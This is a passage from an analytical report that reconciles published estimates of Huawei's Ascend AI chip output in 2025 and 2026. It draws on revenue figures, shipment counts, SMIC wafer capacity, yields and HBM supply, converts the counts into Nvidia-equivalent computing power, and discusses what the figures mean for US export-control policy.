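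At these prices, $7.5 billion pays for about 1.17 million dies. That is between Bloomberg's upper limit of 1 million and Patel and colleagues' forecast of 1.46 million. It also fits Mizuho's forecast of more than 700,000 chips, reported by Wccftech, if about two-thirds were 910Cs. Kessler's figure of 200,000 chips amounts to at most 400,000 dies, about a third of the 1.17 million.

Chips that Huawei keeps for its own cloud, reportedly up to about a third of its 2025 910Cs, may not count as sales. If they don't, Huawei made more chips than the revenue implies, which makes Kessler's figure harder to defend. Patel and colleagues' total would match the revenue if Huawei had kept about a fifth of its chips by value.

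Sales of whole systems have the opposite effect, because the buyer also pays for servers and networking. The 384 910Cs in Huawei's CloudMatrix would cost about $4.9 million as separate cards. If 200,000 chips brought in $7.5 billion, 384 of them would bring in $14.4 million, so the rest of the system would cost nearly twice as much as the cards. That is hard to believe as an average across Huawei's sales. Even if half of the revenue came from other equipment, the other half would pay for about 580,000 dies.

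Timing and prices add smaller errors. Huawei may have sold chips in early 2025 that it finished in 2024, and held some of its 2025 output until 2026. The 90,000 yuan price dates from the start of 2026, and large customers may have paid less. If the average price in 2025 was 20% lower, the revenue would account for almost exactly the number of dies that Patel and colleagues forecast. An error of that size is quite possible, since reported prices for the 950PR in early 2026 differ by nearly as much, at 50,000 and 60,000 yuan.

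For 2026, the same test works on the mix of chips in Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT. The other prices below are from early 2026, converted at 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

```
750,000 950PRs × 50,000–60,000 yuan  =  $5.5–6.6 billion
430,000 910Cs  × 90,000 yuan         =  $5.7 billion
320,000 950DTs × $20,000             =  $6.4 billion
total                                =  $17.6–18.7 billion
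```

The 950PRs and 910Cs alone would bring in $11.2 to $12.3 billion, which leaves almost no room for 950DTs in Huawei's $12 billion forecast. At the 250,000 yuan that Huawei was asking for a 950DT by September, the gap would be even wider. This objection isn't decisive, because the forecast dates from about May, before the 950DT went on sale, and the Financial Times's sources said it could rise if production grew faster than expected. The good fit for the 950PR is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the 750,000 and the $12 billion both come from Huawei's own expectations.

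The US officials' figure of a "few million" 910Cs fits Morgan Stanley's revenue estimate worst. Two million would be worth about $26 billion, more than the $21 billion Morgan Stanley estimates for all Chinese suppliers in 2026. Patel and colleagues thought Chinese HBM could support 300,000 910Cs, which would bring in only about $4 billion, so most of the expected revenue must come from chips outside that forecast.

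A 910C presumably sells for the same price whichever factory made its dies, so we can't tell from the 2025 revenue how many dies were Chinese and how many were Taiwanese. The 2026 forecast is slightly more informative because the Financial Times reported that most orders were for the 950PR, which can't use the 910 dies in Huawei's stockpile. If "most" means more than half of the revenue, Huawei would need to sell at least 680,000 of these chips at 60,000 yuan each, which would require at least 1.36 million new dies, presumably from SMIC. But Huawei may not fill all of these orders by the end of the year.

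### Shipment counts

Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* reports that the market research firm IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, 1.65 million of them from Chinese vendors. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* has the fullest breakdown by vendor. It attributes its table to TrendForce, but the totals match IDC's, so both articles are almost certainly using the same count.

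Figures for the first half of 2026 come from TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), which gives unit counts only for Nvidia and Huawei. Each of the other figures in that column is the vendor's market share multiplied by a total of about 2 million units.

| Vendor | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 |
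| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | about 140,000 |
| AMD | 160,000 | |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 83,000 | about 60,000 |
| MetaX | 66,000 | |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 49,000 | |
| Others | 133,000 | |

The Huawei figure of 812,000 is within 2% of Epoch's 800,000 and Patel and colleagues' 805,000. It is twice McGuire's median scenario and four times Kessler's upper limit.

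The count for early 2026 is consistent with Epoch's figure of 1.5 million chips for the year. Reaching that total would take another 928,000 chips in the second half, 62% more than in the first. Huawei's shipments rose by a similar proportion in 2025, from a little over 300,000 in the first half to about 500,000 in the second. Huawei also expected full shipments of the 950PR only in the second half of 2026. "A few million" would mean at least 2 million, which would require more than 1.4 million chips in the second half.

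IDC's figure of 572,000 is harder to reconcile with forecasts for the 910C. The 950PR entered mass production only in March or April, so 910Cs probably made up most of Huawei's shipments before July. Epoch modelled 430,000 of them for the whole year. If that is right, at least 142,000 of the chips in IDC's figure must have been either other products or chips that Huawei finished in 2025. If Huawei made only 300,000 910Cs, the upper figure given by Patel and colleagues, that minimum rises to 272,000.

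### How independent the counts are

Market research firms usually build shipment counts from interviews with vendors, server makers and distributors, and fill the gaps with models. For Huawei, IDC must have relied on its own model or on private information from Huawei, its customers or its suppliers. Information from customers would be a strong check on the bottom-up estimates. A model of SMIC's output would be the same kind of evidence as those estimates, and figures from Huawei would come from the same source as the company plans reported in the press.

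The close match with Patel and colleagues' forecast is therefore hard to interpret. They published it with almost four months of 2025 left, and their inputs were uncertain by far more than 1%. Some of the agreement must be luck, unless IDC used their figure or both relied on the same information.

IDC's Nvidia figure shows how much the definition of an accelerator matters. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators in the first half of 2026, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market had "dropped to zero", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) pointed out that IDC didn't specify which products it had counted, or whether they included Nvidia's restricted B200 and B300. The count may have included smuggled chips, older stock or less powerful cards. If IDC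 uses an equally broad definition for Huawei, its Huawei figure of 812,000 could include small inference cards that the bottom-up estimates leave out.

Firms disagree widely about foreign suppliers' share of the market. IDC gives Nvidia and AMD a combined 59% in 2025. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that TrendForce put all foreign suppliers at 34% of China's AI server market that year and expected 21% in 2026. Bernstein estimated 40% for Nvidia alone in 2025 and 8% in 2026. Some of this disagreement could come from whether firms count servers, cards or money, but it is too large to treat any one estimate as a measurement.

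DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology research firm, counts only high-end accelerators for cloud data centres. It expects Chinese vendors to ship 2.123 million in 2026, 136% more than in 2025, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. If all of Huawei's 812,000 chips were high-end, all other Chinese designers together would have shipped fewer than 90,000. IDC's count for Cambricon alone is higher than that, so DIGITIMES must use a much narrower definition or a lower figure for Huawei. For 2026, DIGITIMES expects Huawei to ship more than half of the Chinese total, or at least 1.06 million chips. Epoch's figure of 1.5 million would be 71% of that total.

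No shipment count identifies the origin of the dies. But the totals over several years can show whether the TSMC stockpile was large enough. The calculation below adds IDC's count for early 2026 to the shipments that Patel and colleagues estimated for 2024 and 2025, assuming that all of the 2026 chips had two dies:

```
2024 and 2025:                  1,965,000 to 2,218,500 dies
first half of 2026:             572,000 × 2 = 1,144,000 dies
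total:                          3,109,000 to 3,362,500 dies
with an 80% packaging yield:    3,886,000 to 4,203,000 dies
```

The largest published figure for the stockpile is about 2.9 million dies. SMIC would therefore have supplied at least 200,000 of the dies that Huawei shipped by June 2026, and about 1 to 1.3 million if a fifth of packages failed. This is the best outside evidence that SMIC made Ascend dies in volume, but it doesn't hold if IDC counted many small cards. It is also weak evidence about 2025, because the SMIC dies could all have gone into the 2026 chips.

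### Large orders and clusters

TechNode (2025) relayed a Chinese report that ByteDance planned to buy more than 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) of Ascend chips in 2026, after buying almost none in 2025. That is nearly half of the revenue Huawei expected from all its customers. It would pay for about 440,000 910Cs or 670,000 950PRs at early 2026 prices. If Huawei fills the order, output must be well above what Patel and colleagues thought Chinese HBM could support. But an order shows only demand, and buyers who expect a shortage may ask for more than they need.

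DeepSeek's plan has the same limitation. According to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026), the company reportedly intends to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half the 950DTs in Epoch's estimate for 2026, but the site was still under construction in September, so many of the chips may arrive in 2027.

Installed systems are better evidence. TweakTown's *Huawei begins deliveries of CloudMatrix 384 AI clusters in China* reported ten early customers, who would have needed only 3,840 910C chips if each bought one system. In September 2026, Huawei reported more than 1,000 supernodes built with 910C chips, which would contain at least 384,000 chips if each had 384. That count is Huawei's own, and some supernodes may have fewer chips.

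Even 384,000 installed chips don't rule out Kessler's figure, because Huawei could have delivered 200,000 in 2025 and the rest in 2026. They are evidence against McGuire's view, reported in TrendForce's *U.S. Council*, that Huawei could not build such multi-rack systems in meaningful numbers, but they don't show where the dies came from.

### What other designers' accounts add

Cambricon is a listed company, so it has to publish its revenue. It reported 6.5 billion yuan for 2025, according to Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Giant Cambricon Posts First Annual Profit* (2026). Dividing that by IDC's count of 116,000 cards gives about 56,000 yuan a card. Yicai's *Cambricon's Stock Soars to Record High* (2026) gives revenue of 2.9 billion yuan for the first quarter of 2026. If the second quarter was similar, revenue for the half-year was about 5.8 billion yuan, or 58,000 yuan for each of the roughly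 100,000 cards IDC counted. The similar figures suggest that IDC tracked Cambricon's growth well, though it could have overcounted or undercounted by the same proportion in both periods.

Dividing Huawei's revenue by IDC's estimate of 812,000 chips gives about 65,000 yuan per chip, not far from Cambricon's revenue per chip. With only 200,000 chips, Huawei's revenue per chip would be more than 260,000 yuan, nearly five times Cambricon's.

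The accounts also raise doubts about JP Morgan's estimate that Chinese factories would supply Cambricon with only 25,000 to 30,000 large chips in 2025. To account for the reported sales, those chips would have had to sell for 217,000 to 260,000 yuan each. But Cambricon may also have sold smaller chips or older stock. If so, its sales would be as poor a guide as Huawei's to what Chinese factories made that year.

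A count limited to Huawei leaves out slightly more than half of the accelerators that IDC attributed to Chinese vendors in 2025. It leaves out less by value, since Huawei's expected $12 billion for 2026 is 57% of Morgan Stanley's figure for domestic suppliers. Bernstein estimates that the other designers together produced half as much as Huawei, which is consistent with IDC's count if their average chip has about half the computing power of an Ascend.

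Smaller designers can also grow quickly from a low base. Reuters reported that Iluvatar CoreX had doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 units in 2026, about twice the number IDC counted for all of Iluvatar's customers in 2025. Moore Threads had revenue of 1.505 billion yuan in 2025, according to gmt8press (2026). At Cambricon's revenue per card, that revenue would correspond to about 27,000 cards, which would fit easily within IDC's "others".

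## Run the published estimates through one calculation

At a 20% die yield, even the highest published total for 2025 would need only about a fifth of SMIC's advanced capacity, so we can't use wafer supply to tell which total is right. The official 200,000 is easiest to reconcile with the 805,000 from Patel and colleagues if the official figure leaves out chips with TSMC dies. For 2026, the disagreement is mostly about memory, and half of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate use no HBM.

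The calculations below use 80 gross dies per 910-series wafer and an 80% packaging yield, except where they use an analyst's own inputs. In the tables, "published" numbers come from the named sources, and "calculated" numbers are computed from them.

### 2025: from 200,000 to 805,000

Suppose that all 200,000 of the official chips were 910Cs, that 20% of SMIC's dies worked, and that Huawei lost none in packaging:

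```
dies needed:           200,000 × 2      = 400,000
good dies per wafer:   80 × 0.20        = 16
wafers needed:         400,000 ÷ 16     = 25,000 a year, or about 2,100 a month
```

That is less than 5% of the capacity of 45,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have by the end of 2025. The table repeats the calculation for the other totals, as if SMIC had made every die.

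| Estimate for 2025 | Dies in the chips (calculated, except Bloomberg's) | Wafers a month at 20% yield (calculated) | Wafers a month at 40% yield (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, at most 200,000 chips | 400,000 | 2,100 | 1,000 |
| Bloomberg, up to 1 million dies (published) | 1,000,000 | 5,200 | 2,600 |
| Patel and colleagues, 805,000 chips | 1,458,000 | 7,600 | 3,800 |

If 20% of chips were lost in packaging, the number of wafers needed for the first and last rows would rise by a quarter, to about 2,600 and 9,500 at the lower yield. For comparison, Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to process 7,000 wafers a month for AI chips that year.

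Leaving out chips with TSMC dies would by itself explain the official figure. With packaging losses, 805,000 chips use about 1.82 million dies. If 200,000 of those chips were 910Cs with SMIC dies, SMIC supplied 500,000 dies and the stockpile supplied the other 1.32 million. After 2024 production, a stockpile of 2.9 million dies would have had between 1.95 and 2.27 million left, which is more than enough. A stockpile of 2 million would have had between 1.05 and 1.37 million left, so it would have been somewhere between 270,000 dies short and just large enough.

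This explanation reconciles the official figure with Patel and colleagues' shipment forecast, but not with their forecast that SMIC would make nearly 2.5 million dies. If it is right, either SMIC made far fewer dies or Huawei left most of them in storage. JP Morgan's estimate of 600,000 to 650,000 large dies from Chinese factories fits better, since that is enough for 240,000 to 260,000 910Cs. Given the bank's eight-month lag, some of those would not have been finished until 2026.

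Kessler's official figure can describe domestic production only if it includes chips that combine domestic processor dies with Korean memory. IFP cites a forecast that CXMT would make 40,000 HBM stacks in 2025, enough for only 5,000 910Cs.

If only SMIC's dies counted, a low yield could produce the same number. Morgan Stanley's estimate of 84,000 wafers a year is enough for 6.72 million dies. If only 500,000 worked, the yield was about 7%, which is within IFP's range of 5% to 20% but far below the best-supported range of 20% to 40%. A small allocation is more plausible, because at a 20% yield SMIC could have made the dies with 2,600 wafers a month, 6% of its capacity, and it preferred to make phone processors while yields were poor.

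Two moderate changes also work when combined. Halving Morgan Stanley's wafer count and using 12.5%, the midpoint of the range in IFP's paper, give 420,000 good dies, or 168,000 910Cs after packaging.

But neither a low yield nor a small allocation explains the 200,000 figure if it includes chips with TSMC dies. Even the smaller stockpile would have had enough dies left for about 420,000 910Cs in 2025, without any from SMIC. Memory wouldn't have limited Huawei to 200,000 either, since that many 910Cs need 2 million HBM stacks, and Huawei's share of the foreign HBM was probably around 10 million. The officials would have had to believe that the stockpiles were much smaller, or that something else, such as packaging capacity, was limiting production.

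The Commerce Department has never published the basis for its number. It may have left out TSMC dies, used a different stockpile figure, or relied on intelligence that doesn't fit this formula.

### 2026: Grunewald's model from end to end

Erich Grunewald's inputs for 2026 give far more processor dies than Huawei could use. They start from the 270,000 wafers a year that he assigns to Huawei's AI chips:

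```
wafers:             60,000 × 12 × 0.75 × 0.5   = 270,000
good dies:          about 35 per wafer         = 9.4 million
910Cs:              9.4 million ÷ 2 × 0.70     = 3.3 million
HBM to match:       9.4 million ÷ 2 × 8        = 37.6 million stacks
```

His figures of 35 good dies per wafer and a 47% die yield imply about 75 gross dies per wafer. With 80 gross dies per wafer, the model would give 10.1 million good dies and 3.5 million chips.

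Forecasts of China's own production of memory stacks in 2026 run from about 1.4 million to 7 million, far below the 37.6 million that the processor dies would need. With Grunewald's packaging yield of 70%, 7 million stacks are enough for 612,500 910Cs, and the 2 million that Patel and colleagues expected are enough for 175,000. The memory shortage therefore cuts output by 81% in the first case and 95% in the second, compared with what the processor dies could have supported.

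The next table shows the effect of changing one processor input at a time, then two together. The lower wafer figure is Nikkei's 20,000 a month for advanced chips, and the calculation using it keeps Grunewald's shares unchanged.

| Change to Grunewald's inputs | 910Cs the dies allow (calculated) | Finished with 7 million stacks (calculated) | Finished with 2 million stacks (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
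| None | 3.3 million | 612,500 | 175,000 |
| Die yield of 20% | 1.4 million | 612,500 | 175,000 |
| 20,000 wafers a month | 1.1 million | 612,500 | 175,000 |
| Both of these | 470,000 | 470,000 | 175,000 |
| Packaging yield of 80% instead of 70% | 3.8 million | 700,000 | 200,000 |

Cutting the die yield by more than half doesn't change the result on its own, and neither does cutting the number of wafers by two-thirds. Together, the two cuts make processor dies the limit on output, but only if China has as much HBM as the highest forecast predicts. With 2 million HBM stacks, the only change in the table that affects the result is the change in packaging yield.

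SMIC's wafers and yield would matter more if Huawei got much more memory or made chips that don't need HBM, and in Epoch AI's estimate Huawei does both.

### From 200,000 to 1.5 million

The low end of Patel and colleagues' forecast is 250,000 910Cs, which doesn't account for packaging losses. Subtracting 20% for those losses gives 200,000, the bottom of the range for 2026. Kessler's estimate for 2025 is also 200,000, but the two figures are unrelated.

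| Step | Change in chips | Total so far | Published or calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million Chinese stacks, eight per 910C | | 250,000 | Published |
| Subtract 20% for packaging losses | −50,000 | 200,000 | Calculated |
| Make 950DTs with four stacks each | +200,000 | 400,000 | Calculated |
| Use 1.2 million stacks, the supply implied by Epoch AI's count | −160,000 | 240,000 | Change calculated, total published |
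| Add 910Cs from the leftover foreign stockpile | +280,000 | 520,000 | Change published, total calculated |
| Add chips made possible by smuggled HBM | +230,000 | 750,000 | Calculated from two published numbers |
| Add 950PRs, which need no HBM | +750,000 | 1,500,000 | Published |

The first three changes almost cancel out. Epoch AI expects less Chinese HBM to reach Huawei than Patel and colleagues expected for the whole country, but it assumes half as much in each chip, so the two arrive at 240,000 and 250,000 chips. The remaining gap of 1.26 million consists entirely of chips that the earlier forecast left out. The 950PR accounts for 60% of it, the stockpile for 22% and smuggling for 18%.

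These percentages are more reliable than the sizes of the first three changes, which depend on the order in which the changes are made. Packaging losses remove 50,000 chips when each chip has eight stacks. If the switch to four stacks comes first, the same 20% loss applies to 500,000 chips and removes 100,000. The switch adds 250,000 chips if it comes first and 120,000 if it comes last. Every order uses the same assumptions and ends at 240,000 chips.

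One way around this is to average each change's effect over all six possible orders. The switch to four stacks then adds about 182,000, the smaller supply of HBM removes 133,000 and packaging losses remove 58,000. The averages are less arbitrary than any single order, but they still divide up an effect that the three changes produce together.

The later steps mostly avoid the problem because they add separate batches of chips, but smuggling is an exception. In Epoch AI's estimate, 150,000 of the 230,000 chips that the table counts under smuggling are 910Cs with old Samsung memory from the stockpile. Huawei still had that memory because it used smuggled HBM in 2025. Sorting the chips by the memory they contain would put 430,000 under the stockpile and 80,000 under smuggling.

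The order of changes matters most when one of them removes a limit. In Grunewald's model, raising the die yield before adding memory produces no extra chips, but raising it after adding enough memory could produce more than a million. An analyst who attributes part of a gap to yield has therefore made a choice about memory, perhaps without noticing.

The 1.5 million chips also need processor dies. Allowing for packaging losses, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s need nearly 2.7 million small dies and the 430,000 910Cs need about 1.08 million large ones. If SMIC made them all with a 40% yield on the large die and the same defect density on the small one, it would need about 5,500 wafers a month. At a 20% yield on the large die, it would need about 9,700. Both are far below the 22,500 a month that Grunewald's shares imply for Huawei's AI chips. But 9,700 is well above the 7,000 that Morgan Stanley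 expected for 2025, so at that yield SMIC would have had to expand its AI production.

The calculation is a little harder because many of the dies made in late 2026 would go into chips finished in 2027. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's production of Ascend dies to grow about 2.75-fold between the first and last quarters of 2026, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). If output grew steadily at that rate, more than a third of the year's dies would be made in the last quarter.

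### From chips to computing power

A chip count gives equal weight to a 950PR and a 910C, and it can't be compared with Nvidia's count. Analysts therefore convert each chip into a number of H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, or B300s, its much faster successor from 2025. They divide the chip's arithmetic speed by that of the reference chip, but a chip has several speeds, so the result depends on which one the analyst uses.

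A chip's speed depends on the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. FP16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. With fewer bits, the chip does more operations a second, but each one is less precise. Some chips don't support the shorter formats.

| Chip | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | Not supported |
| B300 | | 4,500 | 13,500 |
| Ascend 910C | about 780 (calculated) | Not supported | Not supported |
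| Ascend 950 | | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The speeds are in trillions of operations a second. Epoch AI's ratings use FP8, except for the 910C, which it rates in FP16.

IFP and McGuire use total processing performance (TPP), the measure in the US export rules. TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a thousand 8-bit operations count the same as two thousand 4-bit ones. The B300 is three times as fast in 4-bit format (FP4) as in 8-bit, so its TPP is higher in FP4.

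These choices hardly change the comparison between Huawei's chips and the H100. A 910C is worth 0.76 of an H100 on IFP's conversion and about 0.79 on Epoch AI's. The choices make a larger difference when the comparison is with the B300.

| Chips needed to equal one B300 (calculated) | B300 measured in FP8 | B300 measured in FP4 | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Ascend 910C | 2.9 | 8.7 | 5 |
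| Ascend 950 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 7.5 |

The FP8 and FP4 columns count one 16-bit operation on the 910C as two 8-bit operations, as Epoch AI's rating effectively does. The FP4 column keeps the H100 and 910C at their own best speeds. The TPP column uses a slightly higher speed for the B300 than the other two columns because published specifications differ, which makes the 950 look worse in TPP than in FP4.

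The 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 therefore equal about 387,000 B300s measured by FP8 performance, 232,000 by TPP, or 208,000 by FP4 performance. The choice of metric alone makes the FP8 figure nearly twice the FP4 figure.

In its paper on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, IFP estimated that the United States would obtain 21 times as much of the computing power made in 2026 as China if Nvidia's newest chips ran in FP8, and 49 times as much if they ran in FP4. In its earlier paper, IFP used TPP and estimated 31 times as much. If every American chip were three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, the ratio would have risen from 21 to 63. It rose only to 49, presumably because many American chips, including those that Google and Amazon designed, don't do 4-bit arithmetic.

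The FP8 figure was probably the fairer one at the time. IFP wrote in December 2025 that no flagship model was known to have been trained in FP4, and that most models still used 16-bit formats. When a model generates text, memory speed is usually the limit, so faster arithmetic helps little. Older chips can also store a model's weights in 4 bits and do the arithmetic in 8, which provides much of the benefit of FP4. If developers learn to train in pure FP4, the higher figure will become more realistic, and Huawei's older chips will look worse even if the number of chips stays the same.

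### Why every estimate comes to a few percent

IFP put Huawei's output at 1 to 2% of American output in 2026. McGuire put it at 4% of Nvidia's in his high scenario, and Epoch AI put it at less than 4%. These figures are less consistent than they look because the estimates of Nvidia's output also differ.

IFP's estimate of Nvidia's 2026 output, converted with TPP, is about 16 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates 23 million, and the 4% in McGuire's high scenario implies about 32 million. The estimates differ partly because of the number format and partly because of the forecasts. IFP assumed that the world's stock of Nvidia chips would grow 2.3-fold during the year, while McGuire assumed that Nvidia would make 6.75 million chips, 50% more than in 2025. IFP then compared Huawei with all American designers combined, a total of about 26 million.

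The next table converts the Huawei estimates to H100 equivalents, counting a 910C as 0.79 of an H100 and a 950 as 0.51, then divides each by 23 million.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's chips (published) | H100-equivalents (calculated, except Epoch AI's total) | Share of 23 million (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 950DTs | 120,000 | 0.5% |
| IFP, low end | Equal to 310,000 910Cs | 245,000 | 1.1% |
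| IFP, high end | Equal to 800,000 910Cs | 630,000 | 2.7% |
| McGuire, median | 1 million, half of them 950s | 650,000 | 2.8% |
| Epoch AI, all chips | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 3.8% |
| McGuire, high | 2 million, half of them 950s | 1.3 million | 5.6% |
| US officials, taking "a few million" as 2 million | 2 million 910Cs | 1.6 million | 6.9% |

Even without the first row, which covers only part of Huawei's output, the computing power differs by a factor of more than six across the estimates. Nearly every estimate still fits the description "a few percent" because Huawei's total is small compared with Nvidia's, and a sixfold difference between small shares is only a few percentage points.

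*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of Epoch AI's estimate by Somala and Bye (2026), reports that Nvidia's chip output has roughly 25 times the computing power of Huawei's, because Nvidia makes about four times as many chips and its average chip is nearly seven times as fast. To reach 10% of Nvidia's output in 2026, Huawei would have to make 2.9 million 910Cs or about 4.6 million Ascend 950s.

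The 2025 results follow the same pattern. Huawei's output is 1 to 4% of American output in IFP's five sources, and under 3% or about 5% of Nvidia's in McGuire's scenarios. If IFP's range were calculated against Nvidia alone, its top would be 6%.

Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which matters more when a model is generating text. Epoch AI estimates that chips with Chinese-made HBM have total bandwidth equal to 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026, compared with about 0.5% for arithmetic capacity. On the same comparison, all 1.5 million chips give Huawei 5 to 6% of Nvidia's bandwidth.

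Adjusting for actual performance would probably lower Huawei's share. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, according to McGuire. The 910C's specifications imply 79%. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, so more of its chips' theoretical speed goes unused. Nvidia's output would still be far larger after either correction.

### Which policy questions still depend on the count

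Which count is right doesn't affect whether Huawei can match Nvidia's worldwide output, or whether large sales of American chips would add much to China's supply. McGuire considered exports of 3 million H200s in 2026. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so that would be 3 million H100-equivalents, more than twice Huawei's output in his high scenario and about 12 times the low end of IFP's range.

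Those sales depend on Beijing as well as Washington. By the time President Trump agreed to them, China had begun encouraging companies to use domestic chips, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, an Associated Press story from June 2026. How much that policy hurts Chinese developers does depend on the count, which determines how many of the missing Nvidia chips Huawei can replace.

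The count also determines how many very large data centres China could equip with its own chips. xAI's Colossus, one of the largest American clusters, had 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 newer chips in June 2025, according to IFP. That is equivalent to about 276,000 H100s. IFP's low estimate for Huawei in 2026 equals slightly less than one Colossus, Epoch AI's estimate about three, and McGuire's high scenario nearly five. The difference between one such cluster and five matters more to a government worried about one leading Chinese developer than the difference between 1% and 6% of Nvidia's output.

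Ratios between countries are just as sensitive. IFP reached its 31-fold American lead by assuming that the United States keeps three-quarters of the chips its companies design, and that the output of China's other designers equals half of Huawei's. Under the same assumptions, the lead would be 56-fold with the low end of IFP's range for Huawei, 15-fold with Epoch AI's estimate, and 10-fold with McGuire's high scenario. The fixed ratio for the other designers is questionable, since their output needn't grow when Huawei's does, but most of the difference between these leads comes from the estimates of Huawei's output.

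Feith cited the 1 to 2% share when he told the Senate how far Huawei was behind. That share implies that American output is 50 to 100 times Huawei's. Epoch AI's later count, put on IFP's scale, would raise the share to 3.4%, making American output about 30 times Huawei's.

For memory controls, the sources of the chips matter more than the total. In Epoch AI's estimate, smuggled HBM makes possible about 160,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. Stopping the smuggling would cut Huawei's computing power by 18%, an amount equal to only 0.7% of Nvidia's. HBM controls don't limit the 950PR, which provides 43% of Huawei's computing power.

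Relaxing the controls would have a much larger effect than tightening them. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were not a limit. That would be about 4 million H100-equivalents, or 17% of Nvidia's output. This is the only case in which SMIC's wafers and yield would determine how many chips Huawei could make, because it would need more than 10 million good dies, about as many as Grunewald's inputs allow.
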